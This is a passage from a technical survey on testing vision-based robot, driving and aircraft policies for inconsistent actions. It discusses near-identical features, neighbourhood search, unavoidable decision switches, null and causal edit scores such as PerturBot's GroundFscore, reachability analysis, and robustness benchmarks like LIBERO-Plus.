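With two continuations, that is one half. Each chunk may look reasonable by itself, but together they send the bread towards the skillet and then back towards the plate. A tester can search for this in the policy's runs by comparing two overlapping chunks' predictions for the same future steps. In the ambiguous stretches, the average squared difference was 0.181 for IntentVLA and 0.219 for the policy that received four frames spread over the last 16.

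### Features that almost coincide

Sometimes the image shows what to do, but the vision network's output barely reflects it. Many policies use a vision network pre-trained on a large collection of images and keep it fixed while the rest of the policy is trained. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short*, tested fourteen such networks on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task.

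In a plot of the features (the network's output) for each frame of a demonstration in which the arm picks up an object, the frames where the gripper closes form a tight cluster, because only its fingers move. Frames from the descent and the lift also nearly coincide, because the main visible difference is the height of a small cube. But the arm has to stop, grip and reverse direction during these frames, so the policy must produce very different actions from almost the same input. Recordings of real robots showed similar overlap. The plots reduce the features to two dimensions, which may exaggerate how close they are.

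Success rates give better evidence. Tsagkas and colleagues added the current step number to the policy's input, encoded as sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. The average success rate across the fourteen networks rose from 56% to 63%, and every network improved, by 1 to 15 percentage points. Adding features from recent frames and the differences between them instead raised the average to only 58%, perhaps because those differences were close to zero.

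The effect varied considerably by task.

| Task | No addition | Recent frames | Time signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking an object from a bin | 45% | 38% | 61% |
| Moving an object past a wall | 55% | 71% | 52% |
| Average of all ten | 56% | 58% | 63% |

A time signal shows only how long the run has lasted, so if the gripper misses the object, the signal advances just as it would after a successful grasp. Tsagkas and colleagues expect it to perform poorly in long tasks with several stages. The gains therefore suggest that the policies tracked task progress poorly, but not that the images lacked this information. A person can see the gripper's fingers closing, unlike in the phone example, where a single image doesn't show where the phone came from.

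Networks trained on video did not solve the problem. Three that took 8, 16 and 32 frames at a time scored 57%, 46% and 19%, respectively. They also differ in other ways, so the longer input may not have caused the lower scores.

### What a search of recordings misses

These results also expose a weakness in the nearest-neighbour search. If the encoder gives similar embeddings to states with important differences, the search will return pairs that should receive different actions. It can also miss pairs it should find, because two frames of the same scene under different lamps may have distant embeddings even though a person would treat them as the same situation.

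The search is therefore worth repeating with a second encoder. Searching with the policy's own encoder finds the frames that the policy has trouble telling apart. If a different encoder, or a close-up of the gripper, separates those frames clearly, the image contains the information needed to distinguish them and the policy's encoder is losing it.

Excluding frames from the same moment can also hide cases where a policy abruptly switches actions between consecutive frames even though nothing relevant has changed. The tester needs a separate search for these cases, comparing the policy's single actions, not whole chunks, on neighbouring frames.

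Whichever encoder is used, the search can only find states that were recorded. If every demonstration used the same tablecloth, the log contains no pair with different tablecloths. As with altered images, using frames from the policy's own runs can add mistakes that the demonstrations leave out.

### Searching neighbouring simulator states

In a simulator, the tester can create similar states that are missing. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) describes a method that starts from one state and finds how far that state can change before the policy chooses another action. They designed it to explain individual decisions to people, but testers can also use it to search for sensitive states.

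The method needs a factored state, meaning a list of separate variables such as an agent's position, its direction and the location of its goal. The distance between states s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = Σ_(numerical j) |x_j − x′_j| + (number of categorical variables that differ)

where x_j and x′_j are the values of variable j in the two states. Moving one cell therefore counts the same as changing a colour. Two states are neighbours if they are one such step apart.

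The search begins at the starting state and visits its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. If the policy chooses the original action in a state, the search adds that state to a region and continues from it. If the policy chooses a different action, the search records the state as part of the boundary and does not continue from it. This produces a connected region of states that share the same action and identifies the smallest change that alters the action. The method needs only the policy's outputs, but it assumes that the policy always chooses the same action in the same state.

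Elashkin and Grumberg tried this approach on a policy for MiniGrid, a simple game in which an agent crosses a small empty grid to reach a goal. The policy moves the agent forward in two example states, but the region contains 16 states for the first and only 2 for the second. In the second case, if the agent is one cell higher, the policy turns it right instead. They call this second decision brittle. However, an agent in an empty grid can often take several routes of nearly equal length, so a switch from moving forward to turning isn't necessarily a serious mistake.

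A small region can be a sign of skill. In Taxi, a game in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination, a well-trained policy had a region of 3 states when it picked up the passenger. These states differed only in the destination, which is correct because a pickup works only when the taxi and the passenger are in the same place. When the same policy was driving south towards a passenger, its region contained 125 states. A half-trained policy wrongly drove north from the same starting state, and its region contained 1 state.

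The variables that limit the region are therefore more informative than its size. The destination shouldn't affect whether the taxi picks up a passenger at its location, so it would be a clear fault if the action changed with the destination. A region can also be large because the policy ignores a variable that should affect its action, which is a fault too.

### Extending the search to images

STACHE does not carry over directly to pixels. An 84 by 84 greyscale frame has up to 14,112 neighbours that differ by one grey level in one pixel, and about 100 million states are two such changes away. Almost none of these changes mean anything to a person. Elashkin and Grumberg warn that the results may be harder to interpret if the variables are raw pixels.

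A more practical approach is to search over the simulator's variables and render an image of each state for the policy. The tester would need to choose a step size for each variable, such as 5 mm for a cup's position or 5% for a lamp's brightness. For a robot arm, two actions would count as the same if they differed by no more than a set tolerance. Each action should be compared with the action in the starting state, because comparing each state only with its neighbour would let many small differences add up unnoticed. The tester also has to keep any random noise in the policy fixed and give a policy with memory a suitable history for each state.

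The number of images to render grows quickly. Six variables with up to five steps in each direction require 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. Elashkin and Grumberg also offer a shorter version that stops once it has found all the smallest changes that alter the action. To look specifically for inconsistent actions, the tester can vary only things that shouldn't matter, such as the lamp and the tablecloth, and leave the cup where it is.

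The search covers only the variables on the list. If the simulator has no setting for glare on the table, the search can't reveal whether glare changes the action. The search may also visit states that never occur in use, such as a gripper that overlaps the cup, so the tester has to discard impossible states before counting a changed action against the policy.

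## Deciding whether a changed action is a fault

Testers can find changed actions by altering images, searching for the smallest change that alters the action, or comparing recorded frames. Some of these changed actions are faults, others are harmless, and a few are switches that no policy could have avoided.

### Every discrete policy switches somewhere

Suppose a policy for Pong chooses "up" for one frame and "down" for another. With 8 bits per pixel, a tester can turn the first frame x into the second frame x′ by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time:

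x = x_0, x_1, …, x_K = x′, where K = Σ_p |x_p − x′_p|

The action is "up" at the start of this chain and "down" at the end, so at least one step must change it. The images before and after that step differ in one pixel by one grey level on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference nobody could see.

In the earlier example of an 84 by 84 frame, a ball of four pixels moves ten pixels across a dark background. The ball is 204 grey levels brighter than the background, so four pixels darken by 204 levels and four others brighten by the same amount. Changing one pixel by one level at a time takes 8 × 204 = 1,632 steps. If the two ball positions require different actions, even a perfect policy has to change its action at one of those steps.

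The existence of such a switch therefore proves nothing about the policy. The tester needs to know where the switch lies, how often realistic images fall close to it, and how serious the consequences of switching there are.

In *Buridan's Principle*, written in 1984, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argues that nothing can make a discrete decision from a continuous range of inputs within a bounded time. In his example, a donkey stands between two bales of hay, and its later position depends continuously on where it starts. Some starting positions must therefore leave it between the bales, where it starves. A digital policy can always choose in time because the camera has already rounded the light to whole grey levels, but it must treat some neighbouring images differently.

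One objection to the chain argument is that most images on the chain are unrealistic. Halfway along, the screen might show two half-bright balls, or none. If realistic images lie only near the ends, a policy could change its action only among the unrealistic images in the middle.

But a tester can often build a realistic chain as well. In a simulator, they can move a car sideways across its lane one centimetre at a time and render an image at each position. Suppose the lane is two metres wide, an obstacle stands ahead, and the policy chooses "pass left" from one edge and "pass right" from the other. The policy must switch at least once between two realistic images. One switch in 200 steps is a rate of 0.5%, and a switch near the middle of the lane is sensible. If the policy switches 21 times, 20 of those switches are unnecessary.

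### Continuous actions and obstacles

The argument is weaker for continuous actions because they can change gradually. A steering angle could go from −10 to 10 degrees over the 1,632 steps by changing about 0.012 degrees each time. The angles for neighbouring images would then never differ by more than a tolerance of one degree.

Some tasks require a sudden change in action. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies a car that has to get round an obstacle in the middle of the road. The car should pass the obstacle on whichever side of the road it is already on. If the policy's steering changes smoothly with the car's position, then somewhere near the middle it must steer roughly straight ahead, into the obstacle.

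They prove that if the possible starting states surround the obstacle and the goal is a single region without holes, no continuous policy can reach the goal safely from every start. Similarly, a rubber band around a post can't slide to one side in the plane without part of it crossing the post. They also prove that if the starting states don't surround the obstacle, a continuous policy may be safe by always passing on the same side, but it then takes a needlessly long route from some starts.

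In simulation, Zou and colleagues started the car at the centre and 0.01 m to either side. Their own policy, which can switch abruptly, avoided the obstacle. A continuous policy did not, although its average reward during training was about as high. Similarly, a small mobile robot under a continuous policy avoided a box when starting from either side but hit the box when starting from the middle.

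A consistency test could easily rank the policy that crashes above the safe one. The safe policy steers in opposite directions from two starting positions 2 cm apart, while the policy that crashes barely changes its steering. The theory concerns the vehicle's state, such as its position, rather than camera images, but a policy that uses a camera faces the same problem at the obstacle.

*Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018) reports the same problem for a quadcopter avoiding a spherical obstacle. A small change in the starting state can flip the best path from above the sphere to below it. An ordinary network predicted a path that hit the sphere. A mixture of several networks, which can switch between kinds of path, predicted much better paths, though some still grazed the sphere.

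### Whether the correct action is the same

For each changed action on the list, the tester should first check whether the edit also changed the correct action. Rotating a road picture, for example, can change the correct steering angle, so *DeepTest* (Tian et al., 2017) warns that a different steering angle after rotation is not always a bug.

Whether an edit preserves the task can also depend on what the vehicle is doing. *AutoMT* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to turn traffic rules into metamorphic relations and then edits recorded road scenes to test them. One relation required a car to slow down when the edit added a 50 km/h speed limit sign. An expert objected that a car already below 50 km/h has no reason to slow down. Another relation required a car to keep its speed when the edit added a green light, which is wrong if the car is standing still. To avoid such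 errors, the system applies each relation only to recordings that suit it.

The most direct check is to find the correct action for each image separately. In a simulator, a planner with access to the exact positions can do this. With a real robot, an expert can perform the task from the same state with and without the change. If the two recordings differ by more than the expert's usual variation, the change probably altered the task.

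### Equally good actions and random noise

Next, the tester should check whether both actions are acceptable, as when a policy could safely pass an obstacle on either side. If both are acceptable, the change is harmless. If only one is, the policy has a fault on the image that produced the unacceptable action. If neither is, the policy is wrong on both images, which is a bigger problem than the inconsistency.

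In a simulator, the tester can restore the saved state, execute each action in turn, let the policy continue and check both outcomes. The tester should also check that the policy sticks to its choice over the following frames, because a car that keeps switching sides may hit the obstacle.

Valle and colleagues call violations of their relations only "potential faults", and their results show that a robot can often move very differently and still pass the task check. At a tolerance of 0.1 metres, 7,182 robot runs violated a relation, and 51% of these also failed the task. At 0.3 metres, 2,300 runs violated a relation, and 62% of these failed. More than a third of the runs with the largest deviations therefore passed, though some of those may still have been clumsy or unsafe.

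Small deviations often need no investigation. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. It leaves the thresholds to application experts, who may set stricter ones where safety is at risk.

If the policy draws its actions at random, the tester should also repeat the comparison using the same noise for both images, to rule out chance. If the action changes for only some noise samples, the tester should report how often it changes.

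### Small action margins

A policy may also switch actions because the choice hardly matters. In a DQN, the scores estimate future reward, so the action margin estimates how much reward would be lost by taking the second-best action once. A margin of 0.02 in Pong, where each point is worth 1, suggests that the second-best action is almost as good.

But the policy doesn't always switch to the second-best action. Suppose the scores for the original frame are 0.62 for "up", 0.60 for "stay" and −0.30 for "down". The margin is only 0.02. If the altered frame makes the policy choose "down", however, the estimated loss is 0.92, or nearly a whole point. The tester should therefore compare the two actions that the policy actually chose:

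estimated loss = Q(x, a) − Q(x, a′)

Here a is the action on the original image x, and a′ is the action on the altered image. Both actions are scored on the original image. This matters when the altered image comes from a search for the smallest effective change, because such a search stops just past the decision boundary, where the top two scores on the altered image are nearly equal however important the choice is.

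The estimate of an action's value also comes from the network under test, so it may be wrong. A tester can get a better estimate from a simulator by restoring the state, taking one of the actions, and letting the policy continue from there. The tester repeats this many times for each action and compares the average rewards.

Margins are even harder to interpret for policies that learn by imitation, because their probabilities reflect how often demonstrators chose each action. A 50-50 split may mean that both actions are fine, or that the image leaves out something important (observation aliasing) and one of the actions is badly wrong. When choosing which frames to attack, Qu and colleagues assumed that frames with a strong preference for one action matter most, but no published study appears to have tested how well margins predict how much a switch worsens the outcome.

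### Details that carry information

Finally, the tester should ask whether the altered detail gave the policy information it needed. D'urso and colleagues point out that the same visual detail can be irrelevant in one state and crucial in another. For example, a gripper's shadow hardly matters while the arm is crossing the table, but just before contact it may be the best evidence of the gripper's height, especially with a single camera overhead. If the policy lowers the gripper more slowly once the shadow disappears, this may be a reasonable response to having less information.

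The tester can move the shadow to where it would fall if the gripper were higher. If the policy then lowers the gripper further, it is probably using the shadow to judge height. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the robot will work. A shadow indicates height reliably under a fixed factory lamp but poorly in a kitchen with several lights and a window. If a second camera shows the height directly, the policy doesn't need the shadow, and a change in action when the shadow is missing is harder to justify.

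Weather can also affect which action is correct. The relation in DeepRoad requires the steering angle to stay about the same when snow appears, while AutoMT requires the car to slow down. These requirements are compatible because snow makes the road slippery but doesn't move it. For a policy that controls both steering and speed, adding snow is therefore task-preserving for steering but task-changing for speed.

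### How people judge flagged actions

People could settle many of these questions by looking at the pairs, but few studies have asked them to. The closest example is a survey in *AutoMT*, in which 15 licensed drivers aged 18 to 60 watched 118 pairs of original and edited road videos. For each pair, they judged whether a driving network's predicted speed or steering was reasonable after the edit. The table compares their judgements with the automatic test's results, as shares of all cases.

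| | Test found a violation | Test found none |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers did not find the motion reasonable | 29.3% | 19.0% |
| Drivers found the motion reasonable | 14.8% | 36.9% |

The drivers and the test agreed in 66.2% of cases, which is modest because two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would agree about 50% of the time. The drivers found about a third of the violations reasonable, and the test missed 39% of the motions they did not find reasonable.

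The drivers also disagreed with one another often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.25. This disagreement may explain part of the mismatch between the drivers and the test. In one case, the edit added snow and the network kept its speed. The test counted this as a violation, but drivers thought the road was safe enough. In another, the edit added a red light and the car slowed down. This satisfied the relation, but drivers expected the car to stop.

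Three experts in metamorphic testing had reviewed the relations, and over 93% of the ratings agreed that they matched the traffic rules. But approval of a general rule is evidently weak evidence that it gives the right result for a particular scene.

The survey is limited as evidence about near-identical pairs because many of its edits add a pedestrian or a vehicle, which ought to change the action. Some drivers also complained that the edited videos were blurry or that trees had vanished. Valle and colleagues had two experts describe 192 failures from paired videos of robot arms, which took each expert about an hour and a half. These experts explained what had gone wrong in runs that a test had already flagged, but they didn't judge whether the flags were right.

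In a better survey, people would see each image separately, without the policy's action, and say what they would do before judging whether the policy's two actions were acceptable. Given how much the drivers disagreed, each pair would need several judges.

### Null and causal edits

A short list of changed actions doesn't show that a policy is good, even if every change on the list is a real fault, because a policy that ignores its camera would have an empty list. The tester also needs to measure whether the action changes when it should.

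In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) use two kinds of edit. A null edit preserves the task, while a causal edit changes the task and has a known effect on the correct action. They apply both to three parts of a VLA model's input.

| Input | Null edit | Causal edit |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Add an object away from the gripper's path | Move the target |
| Instruction | Reword it | Name another object |
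| Robot's state and past motion | Reach the same pose by another approach | Close the gripper on nothing |

Let o be the original observation, e(o) the edited one and π the policy. The spurious response R is the average size of the policy's reaction to null edits, relative to the size of the reference action a* for the original observation:

R = average of ‖π(e(o)) − π(o)‖ / ‖a*‖

The causal sensitivity S measures how much of the required change Δa* the policy makes in response to causal edits:

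S = average of (π(e(o)) − π(o)) · Δa* / ‖Δa*‖²

The dot product counts only movement in the required direction. Suppose the target moves 10 cm to the right, so the gripper should end 10 cm further right. If the policy's action shifts 8 cm right and 3 cm forward, S is 8 × 10 / 10² = 0.8. The 3 cm forward doesn't affect S. Liu and colleagues limit R and S to between 0 and 1, so moving too far in the required direction doesn't lower S either.

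They combine the two into a GroundFscore for each kind of input:

GF = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

This is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both S and 1 − R are high. The examples compare it with a simple average.

| Policy | S | R | Simple average of S and 1 − R | GroundFscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds mainly to relevant changes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Responds strongly to everything | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
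| Never responds | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A simple average would give the unresponsive policy 0.50, but its GroundFscore is 0.

Liu and colleagues calculate the score from 100 held-out observations. To find Δa* for a causal edit, they record an expert twice from the same state, once under each condition, and subtract one action chunk from the other. The policy receives the same random noise for the original and edited inputs. They set a minimum for ‖a*‖ so that tiny actions don't inflate R, and discard causal edits that require very little change in action.

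Two of the earlier difficulties remain. The expert may choose a different but equally good route in the second recording, which would distort Δa*. A policy that switches to an equally good action after a null edit also gets a worse score, although it has made no mistake.

### The PerturBot experiment

Liu and colleagues used the score to study shortcuts, which are cues that predict the expert's action in training but aren't the proper reason for it. For instance, an object close to the wrist camera is usually the target in demonstrations, so a policy may reach for whatever is close. PerturBot makes such cues less useful by changing the training data. It adds irrelevant objects to wrist-camera images, more detailed action descriptions, and segments of random motion and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did.

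The researchers trained versions of π0.5, a VLA model that succeeded π0, to put a named object into a named container. The robot had two arms, a camera above the table and a camera on each wrist. Each layout used six objects and three containers from a pool of 100 items. The researchers tested every policy on the same 50 stored layouts, restoring the layout before each run. In separate sets of 50 trials, they tested whether a distractor diverted the robot and whether the robot lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing.

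| Training | Success | Diverted by distractor | Lifted after empty grasp | GroundFscore for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% | 0.28 |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% | 0.29 |
| With added objects in images | 52% | 36% | 80% | 0.51 |
| With detailed descriptions | 54% | 62% | 78% | 0.30 |
| With random and failed motion | 56% | 64% | 44% | 0.29 |
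| PerturBot (all three additions) | 84% | 20% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Ordinary, without wrist cameras | 26% | 12% | 88% | 0.16 |

PerturBot doubled the success rate, from 42 ± 14% to 84 ± 10%, and reduced diversion by distractors from 68 ± 13% to 20 ± 11%. With 50 cases, these 95% intervals are wide, but the two for each measure don't overlap. They cover variation between test cases but not between training runs.

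Each addition mainly reduced the problem it targeted. The added objects nearly halved diversion but hardly affected lifting after an empty grasp, while the random and failed motion reduced that lifting but hardly affected diversion. PerturBot's scores were still well below 1, at 0.62 for images, 0.57 for instructions and 0.53 for the robot's state, so even this policy reacted too little to relevant changes, too much to irrelevant ones, or both.

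The policy without wrist cameras shows why a test that uses only null edits can mislead. Distractors diverted it least often, in 12% of trials, but it had the lowest success rate. In trials that changed which object the robot should pick up, it chose the right one only 48% of the time, compared with 90% for PerturBot and 88% for ordinary training. It avoided distractors partly because it couldn't see objects well enough to find the target.

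A further control confirms that null edits must be made carefully. When the researchers placed the added objects anywhere in the wrist image, including in the gripper's path, success was 40%, compared with 52% when they kept the path clear. An object in the way can make the recorded action wrong, so the policy learned bad movements from some of these training examples. The gap is only six of the 50 cases, but the image score was also lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.51.

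Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did little to reduce reliance on shortcuts. With ordinary training, going from 125 to 1,000 demonstrations raised success from 30% to 48%, but the average GroundFscore only from 0.21 to 0.25. With PerturBot, the same increase raised success from 48% to 96% and the average score from 0.36 to 0.66.

Liu and colleagues used simulation to test whether a policy repeats the familiar operation on an object when the instruction gives a new verb, because the robot's single task could not show this. They used objects that allow two operations, such as pressing or moving a stapler, and asked for the one that was unfamiliar in that scene. After ordinary training, the policy performed the requested operation in 36% of 100 trials and the familiar one in 52%. With PerturBot, the figures were 71% and 19%.

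### How well the score predicts failures

Calculating the GroundFscore requires no robot runs, so it would save much work if it predicted how a robot behaves. Liu and colleagues calculated it for 36 policies, trained in twelve ways with three random seeds each. They then ranked the policies by score, highest first, and by failure rate on trials designed to trigger the shortcuts, lowest first, and correlated the two rankings.

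| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GroundFscore | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.86 |
| Stability alone (1 − R) | 0.44 | 0.09 to 0.69 |
| Responsiveness alone (S) | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.65 |
| Task success | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.60 |

The combined score predicted failures better than either of its parts. Ranking by stability alone put the policy without wrist cameras above the one with ordinary training, which is the mistake the combined score is meant to prevent.

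This is good evidence for measuring both kinds of response, but the correlation of 0.72 comes from a narrow set of policies and trials. All 36 policies come from the same base model and perform the same task, and many share training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies are not independent and widen the intervals to account for it. The trials also targeted the same shortcuts as the edits, so the result doesn't show that the score predicts other failures, such as a dropped cup. No other group appears to have repeated the comparison yet.

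R and S are also worth reporting separately, because very different policies can have nearly the same score. A policy with S = 0.3 and R = 0 scores 0.46, while the one with S = 0.9 and R = 0.7 scores 0.45. The first barely reacts when the target moves, and the second reacts to almost anything. They need opposite repairs, and a search for inconsistent actions would find only the second.

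## Testing whether changed actions cause failed tasks

An inconsistent action is a fault, but it doesn't always make the task fail, because the policy may recover. The tester has to run the policy in closed loop to find out whether it does.

### How an error fades or grows

Suppose a car is driving straight at 20 m/s, and an altered image makes the policy steer 1 degree too far to the left. The car's wheelbase, the distance between its front and rear axles, is 2.8 m. In a simple model that ignores tyre slip, the car turns at a rate of

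v tan(δ) / L = 20 × tan(1°) / 2.8 ≈ 0.125 radians per second

where v is the speed, δ the steering error and L the wheelbase. After t seconds, the car is moving sideways at about 2.5t m/s and has moved about 1.25t² metres to the left.

| Duration of the error | Sideways movement | Sideways speed at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1 cm | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 31 cm | 1.25 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.25 m | 2.5 m/s |

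After 0.1 seconds the car has moved only a harmless centimetre, but it also points slightly to the left. If the policy then only straightens the wheels, the car drifts another metre in four seconds. If it steers 1 degree to the right for 0.1 seconds, the car points straight ahead again after moving only 2.5 cm sideways in total. A single misread frame may therefore do no damage, but dirt on the lens that causes the same error for a full second can make the car leave its lane. So can a single misread image if the policy executes one second of actions per image.

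What happens next depends on how the policy reacts to being off course. Let e_t be the car's distance from its proper path at frame t, and suppose that

e_(t+1) = g e_t

If g is 0.8, an error of 1 cm shrinks to about 0.1 mm in 20 frames. If g is 1.1, it grows to 7 cm in 20 frames and 45 cm in 40. g can also vary with position. A policy that learned from careful drivers may correct small errors near the middle of the lane but increase them near the edge, where the view is unfamiliar. A changed action that is harmless near the middle would then cause the task to fail near the edge.

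### Recorded frames and closed-loop failures

Running a policy on recorded frames, known as offline testing, takes few resources, but the policy's actions don't affect which frame comes next. The average error can therefore hide differences that matter on the road. Suppose the car in the example receives ten images in one second and steers wrongly by 1 degree on each. The average error is 1 degree whatever the direction of the errors, but the car ends up 1.25 m off course if they all point left and only 12 cm off if they alternate between left and right.

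Offline tests also miss differences in how well policies recover. Suppose two policies each have a 0.1% chance of making a mistake on any familiar frame, and a run lasts 500 frames. If the first recovers from each mistake within 10 frames and the second never recovers, the first spends about 5 frames per run off course on average and the second about 107. Both have the same error rate on a recording, because the next frame is always from the expert's path, whatever the policy does.

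Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, compared driving networks' errors on recorded data with how well the same networks drove in a simulator. Prediction error did not reliably track driving quality, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing better recordings and a better error measure improved the correlation considerably. Haq, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, found that large offline errors always came with severe safety violations in closed-loop tests, but that offline tests missed many other violations. Large offline errors are therefore a good reason to investigate, but their absence is weak evidence of safety.

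Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-GAUGE* that for robot arms, too, an early error in perception can shift the whole movement that follows, which a test on static images cannot show. Offline tests can still help decide what to test first, since D'urso and colleagues found that ranking visual conditions by action drift gave nearly the same order as ranking them by failure rate.

### Tracing failures on a runway

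Simulating a run from every possible starting position would take a long time. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found a quicker way to map the failures of an aircraft that steers by camera. They simulated a small Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s, with a camera on its right wing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline, p̂, and its heading relative to the centreline, θ̂. A fixed formula then gives the rate of turn:

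u = tan(−0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂)

The aircraft fails if it gets 10 m or more from the centreline.

The formula shows why a wrong estimate doesn't have to cause a failure. Suppose the heading estimate is correct but the position estimate is always 2 m too far to the right. The aircraft then settles 2 m to the left of the centreline, which is still well within the runway. But if the network mistakes another line for the centreline, the aircraft will steer towards that line.

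Chakraborty and Bansal computed the backward reachable tube, which is the set of all starting states from which the aircraft eventually leaves the runway. Let ℓ(x) = 10 − |p| be the distance to the edge in state x, where p is the true distance from the centreline. The value of a starting state is the smallest such distance along the path that follows:

V(x) = min_τ ℓ(state at time τ after starting at x)

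A starting state is unsafe if V(x) ≤ 0. To find these states, the researchers divided the aircraft's sideways position, distance along the runway and heading into 101 values each, which gives about a million combinations. For each one, a flight simulator produced the camera image, and the network and formula gave the rate of turn. From then on, the calculation needed no more images. It works backwards in time, and in small steps Δt it amounts to

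V(x, t) = min( ℓ(x), V(x + f(x)Δt, t + Δt) )

where f(x) is how fast the state changes under the controller. A state is therefore unsafe if the aircraft is already off the runway or if its next movement takes it to an unsafe state.

Some starting states are unsafe however good the camera is. An aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing 20 degrees outwards will leave the runway before this formula can turn it back. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore repeated the calculation with perfect estimates of position and heading. If a state was unsafe only with the real network, vision caused the failure.

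Many of these failures occurred near the runway's edges. When an aircraft there points outwards, its camera captures little of the runway and the network makes large errors. The unsafe set was also larger to the right of the centreline than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from that side.

The most instructive failure began 110 m along the runway. In the morning, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking in the image with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft completed its run from the same starting position and heading. This is unusually direct evidence that one visual detail caused a closed-loop failure, because the patch changed the network's actions but not the correct way to steer.

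The aircraft also succeeded from this state at night, when the marking was too dark to distort the network's position estimate. To confirm this explanation, the researchers pasted the morning marking into a night image. As they gradually dimmed the marking, the error in the position estimate fell. But from another starting state, 190 m along the runway and near its left edge, the aircraft succeeded in the morning and failed at night because the network could not detect the centreline properly.

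The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days for simulating a run from every state on the grid. Chakraborty and Bansal also report that a random search needed 145 simulations on average to find one case of the marking failure. At about six seconds per simulation, the search would take about 15 minutes, so random simulation is a reasonable way to find a single example. Unlike a single example, the full map shows where failures cluster and how the clusters change between morning and night.

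However, the map can miss failures that occur only between grid points, which are 22 cm apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and about half a degree apart in heading. The number of points also grows quickly with the number of variables. For a wheeled robot with five state variables, the grid had about 24 million points and the analysis took 6.5 days. In one failure, the robot's network placed a target point inside a wall. When the researchers recoloured that wall to match another, the network placed the target at a more sensible point on the floor.

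*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), a later version, replaced the grid with a neural network that approximates the unsafe set for three times of day and two levels of cloud. It also used the failures to train a detector that warns when an image is likely to lead the aircraft off the runway. The detector identified failures better than methods based on the size of the vision network's error or on its uncertainty, which is further evidence that the size of an error is not a reliable measure of its danger.

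### Lighting and camera position

For robot arms, most closed-loop evidence comes from benchmarks that alter a scene and count how many runs still succeed. *LIBERO-Plus* has 10,030 such tasks. The table gives success rates for some of the policies tested on it. The "All changes" figures also include altered instructions, object layouts and starting poses.

| Policy | Standard tasks | Camera | Lighting | Background | Image noise and blur | All changes |
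|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 34.8% | 15.2% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 13.8% | 85.0% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT with varied training | not given | 92.8% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 89.3% | 79.5% |

OpenVLA, the oldest of these policies, almost never succeeded after a change of camera or lighting. Newer policies cope well with lighting changes, but several still fail when the camera moves. ΔWAM, the 2026 policy described earlier, has a higher overall score than any policy in the table, but it is also much weaker under camera changes. The policy in the bottom row of the table has a much higher camera score because it trained on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. This result shows that varied training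 can largely solve the problem for the kinds of camera change it includes, but not that the policy would handle other kinds equally well.

Moving the camera does more harm than changing the light, partly because only moving the camera changes where objects appear in the image. If a camera one metre from a cup is turned by 2 degrees, the cup shifts in the image about as far as if it had been moved 3.5 cm to the side. A policy that judges position only by where the cup appears in the image will reach 3.5 cm off target, and at 10 degrees it will miss by 18 cm. A person would notice that the table and the robot had shifted too, and would still reach for the right place.

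A wrist camera helps because it stays fixed relative to the gripper. Removing it cut OpenVLA-OFT's success under camera changes from 56.4% to 10.4%. *LIBERO-Plus* also attributes much of the newer policies' tolerance of lighting changes to the wrist camera. Three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when the outside camera's image was completely black, but almost never when both images were black. The wrist camera doesn't fully explain this tolerance, though, since OpenVLA-OFT without it still succeeded in 76.8% of runs under altered lighting.

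The camera score also averages results from small and large changes. Some tasks turn the camera by 2 degrees or move it 1% further away, while others double its distance or move it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. A low score therefore doesn't show that a policy fails when the camera moves only slightly.

### Results by strength of change

*LIBERO-MOR* is more useful for judging small changes because it applies each one at three stated strengths. It tests 22 changes at each strength on 40 tasks, with five starting conditions per task, for a total of 13,200 altered runs for each of seven policies. The policies succeeded on 79% to 97% of unaltered tasks and, on average, 40% to 63% of altered ones. The table shows the results for π0.5, which succeeded in 97% of unaltered runs.

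| Change | Strengths | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixel noise | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 on a 0 to 1 scale | 74.0% | 71.5% | 70.0% |
| JPEG compression | quality 90, 50, 20 | 74.5% | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Brightness of the light | changed by 0.1, 0.4, 0.75 | 74.0% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
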